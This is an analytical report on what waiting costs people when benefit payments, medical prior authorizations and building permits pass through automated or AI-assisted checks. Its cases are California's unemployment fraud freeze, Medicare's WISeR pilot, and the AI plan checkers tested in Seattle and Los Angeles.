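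A larger freeze followed after the department hired a fraud consultant in December 2020 to screen nearly 10 million pandemic claims. The consultant flagged 1.1 million as potentially fraudulent, and the department stopped the payments without warning. Claimants had to prove who they were through a new online service or lose their accounts. The department eventually confirmed that 600,000 of the flagged claims were legitimate, but those claimants went several weeks without payments in the meantime.

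This gate applied to people, because their payments would have continued if the department had not run the screen. The Legislative Analyst's Office does not say whether the consultant used machine learning, so the freeze is not clear evidence about AI. It does show the risk of an automated or semi-automated screen producing more referrals than an agency is ready to resolve. ID.me, the company that ran the identity service, told CBS Sacramento that verification requests had unexpectedly risen by 300 percent after the department announced the suspensions.

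#### Was it 1.1 million or 1.4 million?

CBS Sacramento's *1.4 Million Virus Unemployment Claims Suspended In California* gave a larger number at the time. The department said it had found about 3.5 million potentially fraudulent claims. It had already disqualified nearly 2 million of these and suspended payments on about 1.4 million until claimants could prove their identities.

The department's early figure was 1.4 million suspended claims. The Legislative Analyst's Office later gave a figure of 1.1 million for claims that the consultant flagged and the department stopped. The early count might have included duplicates or claims suspended for other reasons, but neither source explains the difference. The later figure is better for calculating an error rate because it comes from the same account as the figure of 600,000 legitimate claims. On that basis, about 55 percent of the frozen claims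 were legitimate. If the true total was 1.4 million, the share was about 43 percent.

#### The claims nobody confirmed

Either percentage could be too low, because the department assumed a claim was fraudulent if the claimant did not confirm their identity when asked. The Legislative Analyst's Office points out that many honest claimants had already used up their benefits and had little reason to reply. Others may have given up after failing to get their documents through.

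In 2020, each of the department's field offices had an average of 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1 percent of callers to its call centres reached a member of staff. Even so, the department disqualified 3.4 million claims during the pandemic because people had not answered its requests for information. About 200,000 people appealed, and the appeals board overturned the department's decision in 78 percent of those cases. People with good claims were probably more likely to appeal, so the 78 percent figure can't be applied to all 3.4 million claims. But so many appeals succeeded that a missing reply is poor evidence of fraud.

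#### What the freeze might have saved

The department had good reasons to act. California's freeze came after enormous losses, whereas Social Security's hold on phone claims turned up two probable frauds. Money paid to a criminal using a stolen name is hard to get back. Identity theft also harms the people whose names are stolen, and the State Auditor expected that helping them would significantly increase the department's work.

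The average state unemployment benefit was about $330 a week. At that rate, the freeze held back about $198 million a week from the 600,000 people with legitimate claims. If the other 500,000 claims were all fraudulent, it also kept about $165 million a week from criminals. The state could still pay the honest claimants later, so the freeze may well have saved public money. This rough calculation leaves out the effects of those weeks without income on 600,000 households, as well as federal supplements and differences between the programmes.

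The Legislative Analyst's Office argues that the department should have warned people and given them 30 days to prove their identities before it stopped any payments. This would have protected most of the 600,000 if the identity service had been able to handle the demand. On the same rough assumptions, it could also have sent up to $700 million more to criminals.

Whether that trade would have been a good one depends on how many of the frozen claims came from each programme. By 2022, the state estimated that criminals might have taken $18.7 billion from temporary federal unemployment programmes, about 13 percent of the benefits they paid, and $1.3 billion from the regular state programme, about 4 percent. The federal programmes lacked the state programme's basic safeguards. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought even the $1.3 billion estimate was too high, partly because it counted missing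 replies as fraud, and suggested the true amount might be as little as $100 million. A freeze that makes sense for a federal programme with few checks could be much too strict for the state one.

The State Auditor found that the department did not reliably track suspicious claims and how they ended, so it could not tell whether its fraud detection tools worked. No unit was responsible for fraud detection as a whole. The State Auditor recommended that the department plan how to test its tools, and that the legislature require it to drop the ones that did not work. The department should also decide before the next recession which fraud checks it could relax to keep payments on time. The audit came out in January 2021, when many people caught in the freeze were probably still trying to get their payments back.

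### What back pay can repair

A delay can harm applicants even when the agency later pays everything it owes. Autor and colleagues note that people whose disability insurance claims are approved late can get up to 17 months of back-dated benefits, without interest, so a slow decision hardly changes the value of their benefits. Yet people who were approved more slowly worked and earned less for years afterwards, and back pay did not restore their chances of finding work.

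The remaining harm may be small for someone who can borrow. A claimant who puts $1,500 of rent and food on a credit card at 24 percent a year owes about $60 in interest after two months. A claimant with no credit might lose their home over the same $1,500, and receiving the money two months later would not restore the tenancy. If an applicant dies, the family can continue the appeal and collect the back pay, but the money comes too late to help the applicant. Provisional payments during the wait could prevent some of these losses, at the risk of paying people who turn out not to qualify.

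The harm from an extra day of waiting can also increase suddenly, so the thirtieth day may be far more harmful than the third. Suppose a household has $900 in savings and spends $450 a week. It can get through the first two weeks of a delay, although it will worry and have less to fall back on. In the third week it has to borrow or go without, and a missed rent payment could start an eviction soon after that.

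The average wait is a poor guide to harm. If one office makes ten people wait 10 days each, and another pays nine people immediately but makes the tenth wait 100 days, the average is 10 days in both. If each person has enough savings for 14 days, nobody at the first office runs out of money, but the tenth person at the second runs out 86 days before the payment comes.

Each extra week of delay does not necessarily do more harm than the last, though. Once a family has lost its home, another week may add less harm than the week before the eviction did. In the disability study, each extra month of waiting did less damage among everyone who eventually won benefits, who waited 15.3 months on average, than among people approved at the first decision, who waited 3.6 months on average. This could be because longer waits do less harm per month, but Autor and colleagues think it is more likely because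 the two groups had different medical conditions. So it is still unclear whether a tenth month out of work damages someone's career more or less than a second.

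## What waiting for medical authorization costs

Medical treatment can be delayed in much the same way as a benefit payment. Under prior authorization, an insurer pays for a treatment only if it approved the treatment in advance. This check can prevent unnecessary procedures, but patients go untreated while they wait, and a back payment can't make up for weeks of pain.

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Private insurers run one part of it, Medicare Advantage, and require nearly all their members to get prior authorization for some services. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, has rarely required it. In 2023, the requirement applied to less than 1 percent of traditional Medicare's spending on Part B, which covers doctors and outpatient care, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model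 broadens prior authorization requirements*.

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot requires advance approval for 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections for back pain. A private technology company reviews the requests in each state, and CMS encourages these contractors to use AI.

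### How a request travels

A doctor who wants to give a patient a spinal injection sends the contractor a form with visit notes, scans and details of earlier treatment. The contractor first checks that the service, doctor and patient all fall under the pilot. It then compares the records with Medicare's coverage criteria, according to *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* by Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington.

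CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible, but a clinician must review any request before the contractor refuses it. The contractor should normally decide within three days, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient's life or health. By comparison, insurers have seven days for standard requests under a federal rule described by Penn LDI, a health economics institute.

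The doctor also needs a tracking number to put on the claim. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) warns that creating one can take 24 to 36 hours. If the contractor refuses the request, the doctor can resubmit it any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. A formal appeal comes after the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused to pay.

Doctors can also treat the patient without asking for authorization first and let the contractor review the claim afterwards. But a doctor who does this risks never getting paid, so many patients will wait.

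WISeR gates both people and the AI. Treatment that would otherwise have gone ahead must wait for authorization, and automated refusals must wait for a clinician's review.

A three-day check doesn't have to delay care if the clinic's next free appointment is two weeks away, because the approval can arrive well before the visit. The check delays care when it takes longer than the wait for an appointment, or when the clinic won't book one until it has the approval.

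CMS left out emergency care and services that would be dangerous to delay, so the main harm from waiting is likely to be pain and lost mobility. That could change, because CMS considered adding cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances in later years, according to a 2025 planning document obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Delaying cancer treatment could be dangerous even when the same wait would be tolerable for a knee procedure.

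### What happened to patients

The most detailed figures on waiting come from Washington State, where the hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April 2026. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, reports that procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. At the University of Washington's medical system, replies took an average of 15 to 20 days, and almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections.

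The survey points to a serious problem but measures it poorly. Hospitals have an interest in the result because they do the extra paperwork and lose income when a contractor refuses a request. Cantwell is also a critic of the pilot. The report gives four to eight weeks as both the time to get approval and the time to complete the procedure. The earlier figure of two weeks probably refers to completion, since most of these services needed no approval before 2026.

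The University of Washington's figures have a similar flaw. The report gives approval times before the pilot as one day for urgent requests and three days for others. These are the same as the targets it quotes for the pilot, so they may not be measurements.

Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman, waited more than seven weeks for approval of an injection for back pain so severe that he could not drive or leave the house. The contractor took at least three weeks to refuse the first application, on 4 March, and almost four more to approve the injection, on 30 March. Edgerly tried to pay for it himself but could not do so during the appeal. After he had the injection, he could walk again.

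Even a short delay can be a burden for people who live far from a clinic. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for an injection. In February, Curry made the trip and learned that he needed approval first. He returned for the injection about a month later, and the two round trips took ten hours in total.

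EFF sued CMS for records of the pilot and published about 1,000 pages of them. One status report listed a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. That extreme case is weak evidence of the typical wait, but EFF found that contractors missed the three-day target for a significant number of requests. Doctors in Ohio reported waits of several weeks. One doctor had cases that had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number, and another had watched three patients cry while waiting for approval to have spinal fractures repaired. These complaints came from a feedback form, which doctors with problems were probably more likely to fill in.

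CMS has given a much more favourable account, saying that decisions took between one day and about three, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) signed by 31 House Democrats. The signatories argue that this counts only the time until the contractor decides, and leaves out the time until the doctor receives a tracking number. They asked for medians and percentiles for each stage, which would reveal the slowest cases.

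### What CMS told its contractors

CMS's private letters were less reassuring than its public statements. Hanson's Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes letters the agency sent to four of the six contractors between January and March.

| Contractor | Problem CMS raised | Contractor's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
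| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after a one-month extension | None in the released records |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said it was meeting deadlines by 28 February |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and a questionable pattern of refusals | None in the released records |

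The letters are stronger evidence of delay than the hospital survey, because CMS had reason to want its own pilot to look successful. But as Hanson points out, they do not establish that patients lost necessary care or track individual patients. A patient whose case was "awaiting a decision letter" might have been in severe pain or might have had an appointment still a month away.

It is also unclear how far CMS went in disciplining Virtix. DelBene and EFF both say the agency ordered the company to submit a corrective action plan for missing the three-day target, but Virtix told Healthcare Dive that it had not received one (*Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, 2026).

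### Threshold, software, staff or money?

Only some of this waiting came from the gate's threshold, which in WISeR is roughly how clearly a request must meet Medicare's criteria before the contractor approves it. A strict threshold sends more requests to clinicians and leads to more refusals and resubmissions. The last four weeks of Edgerly's wait fit this pattern, and so does EFF's finding that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. Virtix and one other contractor together refused over 20,000 requests, though one patient could account for several and some requests may have lacked documents.

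Broken software better explains other delays. Zyter said that its technical faults did not affect clinical review, which would mean that Arizona patients were waiting to hear about decisions the company had already made. In Ohio, Innovaccer had told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Some patients there may therefore have waited weeks for paperwork on a guaranteed approval, and a looser threshold would not have shortened their wait.

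There is less evidence about staffing. New Jersey's backlog could mean that Genzeon had too few reviewers, but a faulty computer system that held up the letters could have produced the same figure of 459 cases. DelBene's letter reports that some doctors spent up to 90 minutes on the phone just to schedule a discussion with a clinician that took place a week or more later. Requests could also stall at hospitals when an employee was away, because Virtix's portal let only the person who had submitted a request see its progress.

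The contractors mostly blamed a rushed start. CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it, and about a month before the launch Innovaccer warned that its software lacked features and had not been fully tested. This supports the contractors' explanation but does not excuse CMS, which chose to go ahead. The Washington hospitals were still reporting long waits in mid-April, so the trouble also lasted beyond the first few weeks.

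The payment system gives contractors a reason to refuse requests. According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), WISeR contractors receive a share of the spending they avert, while the companies that normally process Medicare claims receive the cost of their reviews. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the agency calculates the payment by starting with the average regional price of the service, applying a discount and a payment rate, and adjusting the result for the contractor's accuracy and speed.

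*WISeR Under Scrutiny*, an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports EFF's allegation that contractors can collect up to 20 percent of the savings. If a treatment costs $1,000 after the discount and the rate is 20 percent, the contractor earns $200 for refusing it and nothing for approving it. EFF found that a low score for quality reduces payments by only 5 to 10 percent, so a contractor with a poor record would still earn at least $180 for each refusal.

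CMS built protections into the pilot. A contractor earns nothing from a refusal that the doctor overturns by resubmitting or appealing. It is paid only once per patient for each service, however many times it refuses, and it bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission. CMS can also withhold payments or remove a contractor from the pilot. These rules discourage refusals that a doctor is likely to fight, but do much less to discourage those a doctor will accept to avoid more paperwork.

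The incentive to be slow is weaker and less direct. A contractor saves money by hiring fewer reviewers and loses only a little, through its quality score, when an approval is late, but it isn't paid for each day of delay. The published records do not show that any contractor delayed requests on purpose or refused a sound request to earn more.

### Fewer treatments, for unclear reasons

The first study of the pilot's effects, published in *JAMA* by researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University, found an immediate drop in treatment. The researchers used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country over the two years before the pilot and its first six months. The University of Minnesota summarises the study in *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*.

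Spinal injections fell 15 percent relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other services fell about 20 percent. Services that CMS had planned to include but then postponed did not decline, so the authorization requirement probably caused the drop. The effect on injections shrank from about 21 percent in the first quarter to 9 percent in the second, while the effect on the other services shrank only from 21 percent to 18 percent.

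Hannah Neprash, the lead author, said that the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The totals also don't fully separate cancelled treatment from late treatment. If the pilot had only delayed every injection by 19 days, injections in the first quarter would have fallen by about 21 percent without anyone going untreated. The second quarter would have returned to normal, so the remaining 9 percent drop looks more like lost care. But delay alone could also cause a drop of that size, because many patients have injections repeatedly. Someone who goes from one injection every 91 days to one every 100 days gets 9 percent fewer over time.

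In *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026), Michael Barnett, a physician and co-author, suggested that doctors may be adapting quickly. If so, the pilot could add a lot of paperwork while changing little about who gets treated.

### How much is at stake in the pilot

So far the pilot affects a small share of patients. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, found that about 207,500 people in the six states used one of the services in 2024, roughly 3 percent of those with traditional Medicare there.

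The services accounted for $12.3 billion, or 5.3 percent, of Part B spending nationwide. Skin substitutes, which doctors use to treat wounds that won't heal, made up 83 percent of that amount. Their average price per service had risen from $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, and authorization does not lower prices. In January 2026, CMS separately cut its payments for skin substitutes nationwide, which it expects to reduce spending on them by nearly 90 percent. Most patients who need the new authorization want treatment for pain, which costs Medicare far less.

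The services other than skin substitutes cost about $2 billion nationwide in 2024, and about a fifth of all patients lived in the pilot states, so those states' share was roughly $400 million. A lasting fall of 15 to 20 percent would save roughly $60 million to $80 million a year, or about $290 to $390 for each person who normally uses the services. The contractors' fees and the extra work in clinics would reduce these savings, which would also shrink if the effect kept fading.

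The pilot's future was still unsettled in early December 2026. In June the House Appropriations Committee had approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. According to Hanson, the temporary spending law that kept the pilot running was due to expire on 11 December. *Year-end health deal's winners and losers* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported on 8 December that Congress was still putting together a health package to go with the next funding bill.

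### Refusals and appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage has used prior authorization on a much larger scale, so it offers better evidence on how often refusals are wrong. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) found that insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests that year, or 6.4 percent. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of those they reconsidered. Some of these insurers used AI, but the figures do not separate AI decisions from human ones.

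DelBene's letter cites similar findings from the inspector general of the US health department. A 2018 report found that insurers reversed 75 percent of refusals on appeal, and a 2026 report put the figure at 95 percent for post-acute care, which patients need after a hospital stay.

As with California's unemployment appeals, these rates cannot be applied to refusals that nobody appealed. An appeal may also succeed only because the doctor added a missing document. By KFF's figures, successful appeals made up only about 10 percent of all refusals. The rest include some that were correct and some that nobody had time to appeal.

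A random sample gives a better estimate of wrongful refusals than a count of successful appeals. In 2022 the inspector general reported on a sample of refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued during one week of June 2019. Reviewers found that 13 percent of the refused authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If that rate still held in 2023, insurers would have wrongly refused about 400,000 requests that year, more than the number of successful appeals.

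Refusals are also only part of the harm. Insurers approved about 94 percent of requests in 2023, and those patients may have waited too. If the check delayed an approved patient's treatment, that delay was a false block, and reversal rates do not include it.

### Does the delay damage health?

In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey of 1,000 physicians, 93 percent said that prior authorization delayed care, and 29 percent said that it had led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients. The survey does not measure the risk to a patient, because it counts a doctor who has seen one such event in thousands of requests the same as a doctor who sees one every month. The association also campaigns against prior authorization, and doctors may blame the process for harm that would have happened anyway.

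Patient records give more direct evidence, though mostly about refused rather than late treatment. Myers and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Access to Prescribed PCSK9 Inhibitors on Cardiovascular Outcomes*, studied people whose doctors had prescribed a powerful cholesterol-lowering drug. Those whose insurers rejected the prescription later had roughly 10 percent more heart attacks, strokes and similar events than comparable people whose insurers paid. The researchers matched the groups on their medical records, but the groups could still have differed in ways the records missed.

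Mark, Parish and Zarkin (2020) studied what happened when Medicare drug plans stopped requiring authorization for buprenorphine-naloxone, a treatment for opioid addiction. Prescriptions rose, while addiction-related hospital admissions and emergency visits fell. Because the study compared plans before and after their rules changed, sicker patients are less likely to explain the result. The finding is also plausible because a person who is ready to start addiction treatment today may not be ready next week.

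Neither study involved an AI gate, and both concern drugs with large proven benefits. Delaying a less beneficial treatment does less harm, so the harm from waiting depends heavily on which treatments an insurer chooses to check.

### The case for authorization

*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot-Goldberg, Burn and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence in favour of prior authorization. It covers Medicare's prescription drug programme, in which private plans decide which drugs need approval, and does not examine AI.

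People who choose their own plan may pick one that covers the drugs they already take, which would distort a comparison between plans. The researchers avoided this by studying people with low incomes, whom Medicare assigns to a default plan at random if they do not choose one. Two similar people could therefore end up in plans with different restrictions on the same drug.

A restriction reduced use of the drug by 26.8 percent. About half of the people who would otherwise have taken it switched to a related drug, and the other half took neither. The restrictions reduced drug spending by $96 per person a year, or 3.6 percent, and added about $10 in paperwork costs, for a net saving of $86. They were therefore worthwhile if the drugs people went without were worth less than $86 a year to the average patient.

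Based on the choices patients made, Brot-Goldberg and colleagues concluded that the savings probably exceeded what patients would have been willing to pay for the drugs they lost. This seriously challenges the view that authorization is mere red tape. In this case the paperwork cost far less than it saved, and many patients got a substitute drug.

The study's main weakness is how it values the lost drugs. Willingness to pay can be a poor guide to medical benefit, because patients may not know how much a drug protects them, and people with little money cannot pay much for it. A restriction that saves $86 per person could still be bad if it causes an occasional stroke.

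The savings came from people not taking drugs rather than from the wait itself, so a plan that made the same decisions within an hour should keep most of the money. It might lose some, because the prospect of paperwork and delay probably discourages some doctors from prescribing a restricted drug. But those savings depend on how much trouble a doctor will put up with, which may have little to do with how much the patient needs the drug.

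## What waiting for permits costs

A delayed building permit also hurts people who never applied for it, while a delayed benefit payment or operation mostly hurts the applicant. If a block of 45 flats opens a day late, its future tenants lose 45 days of housing between them, and none of them can complain to the permit office because nobody knows yet who they are. A late permit for a clinic or power line harms future users in the same way.

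Applicants also pay for delay. A developer who borrows $1 million at 8 percent interest to buy land owes about $220 a day, whether or not anyone is building on it. During the wait, interest rates or building costs may rise until the project would lose money. If the developer then gives up, nobody gets the homes, even if the city would have approved them a month later.

The best measurements of these costs come from Los Angeles. They concern ordinary permitting by human officials, without an AI gate.

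### What builders pay to skip the wait

Builders in Los Angeles County can buy land with "ready-to-issue" permits, for which the seller has already taken a full set of plans through approval. The buyer can start building immediately, but only to the approved design. In some neighbourhoods these plots make up one in four land sales. Most of the sellers are specialists who buy raw land, get permits for it and resell it.

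*How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?* (Soltas and Gruber, 2026) used this market to estimate what permitting costs. Approved plots tend to be smaller and in areas with more expensive land, so a simple comparison with unapproved plots would be misleading. The researchers therefore looked at plots that owners had advertised more than once, and compared price changes for plots that gained permits between listings with price changes for plots that stayed unapproved. This removes the effect of anything permanent about a plot, such as its view or slope.

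The data covered 95,724 properties listed from 1995 to 2024, about 5 percent of which appeared both with and without permits. A language model used the estate agents' descriptions to identify which plots had permits. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 92 percent of the model's "fully approved" labels.

Permit approval raised the price of vacant land by 50 percent, or about $48 per square foot. The premium was 10 percent for plots that already had a building, partly because the building itself had value and some of the permits covered only an extension.

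Adjusting for changes in the neighbourhood lowered the estimated premium by only about 6 percentage points. The adjustment was needed because a neighbourhood could have become fashionable at about the time its plots gained approval, which would inflate the estimate. Prices also showed no unusual rise until about two years before approval, when sellers began to advertise that permits were in progress.

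Builders who bought approved land were also more likely to finish within four years of the purchase. About 35 percent of comparable projects without permits would have been complete by then, and approval raised that share by about 10 percentage points. This result is less certain than the premium because it compares different projects on different plots, and faster builders may prefer approved land. A gap remained after ten years, when slow projects should have caught up, which suggests that some unapproved projects never got built. However, the size of that gap depended heavily on which differences between projects the researchers adjusted for.

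Soltas and Gruber estimate that buying land with permits already approved shifts the wait from the buyer to the seller almost one for one. Sellers had typically owned the land for three years by the time they got the permits. The plot stands empty either way, so future tenants benefit only if the city approves plans faster.

### Waiting, effort and uncertainty

A builder might pay the premium to avoid the wait or to avoid the work of applying. In Soltas and Gruber's model, the two add up as follows:

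premium = expected wait in years × (yearly discount rate + yearly cost of effort)

The discount rate is the annual return a builder wants for tying up money, and the cost of effort is a share of the raw land's value. A builder who expects a three-year wait and wants a 10 percent return would pay 30 percent more to skip it, even if applying took no work. If applying also cost 5 percent of the land's value each year, the premium would rise to 45 percent.

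The researchers used the difference in completion times between approved and unapproved land to estimate how much of the 50 percent premium for approved land reflects waiting. At a 10 percent discount rate, waiting alone would justify a premium of 27 to 45 percent, depending on the adjustments. They conclude that about half of the actual premium reflects waiting, including the risk that a project never gets finished, and the rest reflects effort. The estimate is imprecise, and they cannot rule out that waiting explains the whole premium.

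*How do you get a housing permit in California?* (Christopher, 2026) reports that permit fees and design work cost about 14 percent of the raw land's value on average, and that some Californians make a living guiding applicants through the process.

Approval may also reassure a buyer that the land has no hidden problem, such as contaminated soil. The premium was higher in areas with more lead pollution, and Soltas and Gruber use this to estimate that reassurance could explain at most 40 percent of the premium. That figure is an upper limit on a competing explanation, so it shouldn't be added to the shares for waiting and effort.

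The split affects which reforms would help. Hiring more reviewers, or setting a deadline after which an application counts as approved, would shorten the wait but do little to reduce the work for an applicant who still has to produce the same thirty documents.

### How many homes faster approval could add

Gabriel and Kung (2024), in *Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply*, a study from UCLA's Anderson School of Management and California State University, Northridge, estimated how many more homes Los Angeles would get if it approved them faster. In their model, a builder receives a price *p* when a home is finished and pays a cost *c* every year until then. With a discount rate *r* and a development time of *x* years, the project is worth this much today:

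value = (*p* + *c*/*r*) × e^(−*rx*) − *c*/*r*

Suppose a home takes four years to develop, costs $50,000 a year during that time, and will sell for $500,000. At a 10 percent discount rate, the project is worth about $170,000 at the start. If approval came five and a half months sooner, the project would be worth about $201,000, so more projects would be worth starting. The model also subtracts a penalty for unpredictable timing, because builders dislike risk. A builder who finishes sooner can also start the next project sooner.

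The data cover 2,677 apartment projects that received city permits between January 2010 and November 2022 and were either complete or still active. Approval took an average of 652 days, and construction took 863. A quarter of the completed projects took 4.8 years or more in total. Of the 120,213 homes, 48,681 were still unfinished when the data ended.

They then simulated what would have happened if every approval had taken 25 percent less time. Builders would have completed 8,478 more homes by November 2022, an increase of 11.9 percent. The simulation kept the same list of projects, so the increase consists entirely of homes finished earlier, such as a block that opened in 2022 instead of 2023.

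To estimate how many extra projects builders would start, Gabriel and Kung compared the city's 15 council districts over time. Builders started fewer projects in districts where recent approvals had been slow or unpredictable. On this evidence, cutting both the average approval time and its variability by 25 percent would increase starts by 20.9 percent. Combining the two effects, they estimate that the city would have gained 33 percent more homes, or 23,634. (Multiplying the two percentages, which is the method they describe, gives about 35 percent, so the published figure may include a further adjustment.)

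The 33 percent is much less certain than the 11.9 percent. Local opposition could slow approvals in a district and also deter builders, in which case faster approvals alone would achieve less. The estimate also leaves out changes in prices and costs. If every builder sped up, they would compete for the same workers, and the new homes would lower rents, making later projects less profitable. On the other hand, the records exclude projects whose permits expired or were closed, so they cannot be used to count the homes the city lost because builders gave up.

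Even a perfect AI plan checker could not have achieved the whole 25 percent, because checking plans faster does not shorten public hearings. Large projects in Los Angeles need a planning decision, often with hearings and appeals, before they get a building permit. A full environmental impact report was associated with 504 extra days of approval time.

### Seattle's test of an AI plan checker

Seattle tested AI on the more technical part of the process. Its *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, completed in June 2026, evaluates a tool that applicants would use before submitting their plans. CivCheck uses AI to extract information from the drawings and forms, then applies fixed rules to decide whether each requirement is met. City staff would still review every application, so the tool is not a gate. The hope is that staff would find fewer mistakes and send fewer applications back.

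Seattle reviews plans in two stages. Staff first screen an application for completeness, and several teams then check whether the design follows the zoning and building codes. The city tested the tool on both stages in 2025, using applications for small residential buildings.

| | Completeness screening | Plan review |
|---|---|---|
| Applications tested | 29 | 57 |
| Types of check | 34 | 67 |
| Main result | Found 48 of the 55 errors it was set up to find (87%) | Agreed with city reviewers on 91.7% of checks |
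| Missed problems | 7 errors | 6.4% of checks |
| Needless flags | 4 missing surveys that staff had waived | 1.9% of checks |

CivCheck found 87 percent of the known errors it was set up to check for. Staff had also rejected applications for 35 other reasons that the tool did not cover, so it found 53 percent of all the problems.

The 91.7 percent includes all the requirements that the designs plainly met, so the rate of missed errors could still be high. For example, if 15 percent of checks involved a real problem, missing problems in 6.4 percent of all checks would mean missing more than two in five problems. The city did not publish the figure needed to calculate the true rate. In a separate measure, it also counted silence as agreement, and reviewers left no feedback on 93 percent of checks.

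The needless flags show why staff sometimes need discretion. CivCheck flagged one project for a missing land survey because the site had steep slopes, but all the work was inside an existing basement. Staff had consulted the city's geotechnical team and waived the requirement.

The time savings are projections, since no applicant used the tool on a live application.

| Median time | Actual | With the checks tested | With broader automated checks |
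|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness screening | 54.5 days | 29 days | 8 days |
| Plan review | 161 days | 146 days | 117 days |

The city's headline figure is a 46-day reduction in screening time, which would be possible only if the tool covered every completeness check and applicants fixed every error before submitting. The tool as tested would save about 25 days if applicants fixed every error before submitting.

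Either saving might also overstate the time applicants would gain, because the 54.5 days include time they spent correcting their plans after submission. If an applicant needs three weeks to get a missing survey, doing so before submission shortens the city's recorded time by three weeks but not the applicant's total wait. The applicant gains time by avoiding a wasted round of review, which takes about a month.

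Seattle recommended a voluntary pilot of a tool that would check only whether permit applications were complete. The city expected the largest savings from that check, and a rule that looks for a signature is easier to write than one that decides whether a complicated design meets the code. Some of the city's requirements were too ambiguous to automate. Staff also worried that applicants would take a pass from the tool as proof that their design met the code. Builders and architects told the city that an unreliable tool could become one more hurdle.

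### Claims and measurements in Los Angeles

Los Angeles adopted a similar tool, eCheck, after the fires of January 2025 destroyed thousands of homes. Its developer, Archistar, made far larger claims than Seattle did. In a presentation included in LA County's *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026), the company said building approval often takes more than 12 months. It said its tool could cut this to one or two months with a single human review, or make approval "instant" in cities that allow full automation.

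The county does not allow that. County staff still review the plans, and the same presentation lists structural plans, energy documents, and mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans as things the tool cannot yet check. On its *LA County eCheck* page, Archistar promises pass or fail results "instantly", but LA County told residents at the launch that results could take up to 10 business days. In Texas, the City of Austin says the company's tool typically produces a report within one business day.

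The one measured result comes from the California Governor's Office's *Governor and LA Rises announce new online resource* (2025). In Los Angeles County, average staff review time for applications with an Archistar report was 54 percent lower when the owner was rebuilding much the same house, and more than 36 percent lower for other rebuilds.

These differences are large, but the announcement omits the number of applications and whether the two groups were otherwise similar. Owners chose whether to use the tool, and those with well-organised architects may have been more likely to try it. Their plans would probably have gone through faster anyway.

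It is also unclear what the 54 percent measures. The county planner Glenn Kam, quoted on the reseller Carahsoft's page *AI-Powered Permit Review Software for Government Agencies*, describes it as the reduction in time from submission to clearance. Unlike staff review time, that could include weeks the owner spent revising the plans.

The difference matters because staff review is only a small part of the wait. The governor's office said that rebuilding permits took just under three months on average, including less than 30 days of local review. If the figures were 90 days and 30 days, cutting review time by 54 percent would save 16 days, or 18 percent of the total. A family in temporary housing would still welcome that, but it is much less than reducing a 12-month wait to an instant. The state had also suspended environmental rules for these rebuilds and paid for extra staff, so the tool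 does not fully explain the short wait.

### When a human sign-off adds no delay

A human sign-off delays a permit only while the permit isn't waiting on anything else. Suppose an AI tool finds that a design meets the zoning rules, and a planner needs five days to confirm this. If structural engineers need 30 days to check the same plans and the planner does the review at the same time, the permit arrives on day 30 with or without the sign-off. If the planner starts only after the engineers finish, it arrives on day 35.

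Suppose that 80 out of 100 applications will wait at least five days for a missing document or another team, and the other 20 have nothing else outstanding. A planner who confirms the tool's findings straight away delays only those 20, by 100 days in total, which averages one day across all 100 applications. A planner who does the same check only after everything else is ready delays all 100, by 500 days in total, or an average of five days each.

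Requiring a planner to sign off on zoning files assumes that the planner has time to spare. If files pile up, the sign-off can become the slowest step, and the harm from delay can grow quickly.

Seattle's report describes a similar problem. An average of six teams review each application at the same time, so speeding up one team shortens the wait only if that team is the slowest. Applications also went through an average of 2.55 rounds of completeness screening, so the typical applicant had to correct and resubmit at least once. Removing a human sign-off would not fix incomplete applications, but a checklist that catches missing documents before submission might save a month. One Seattle reviewer suggested that checklists could help with or without AI.

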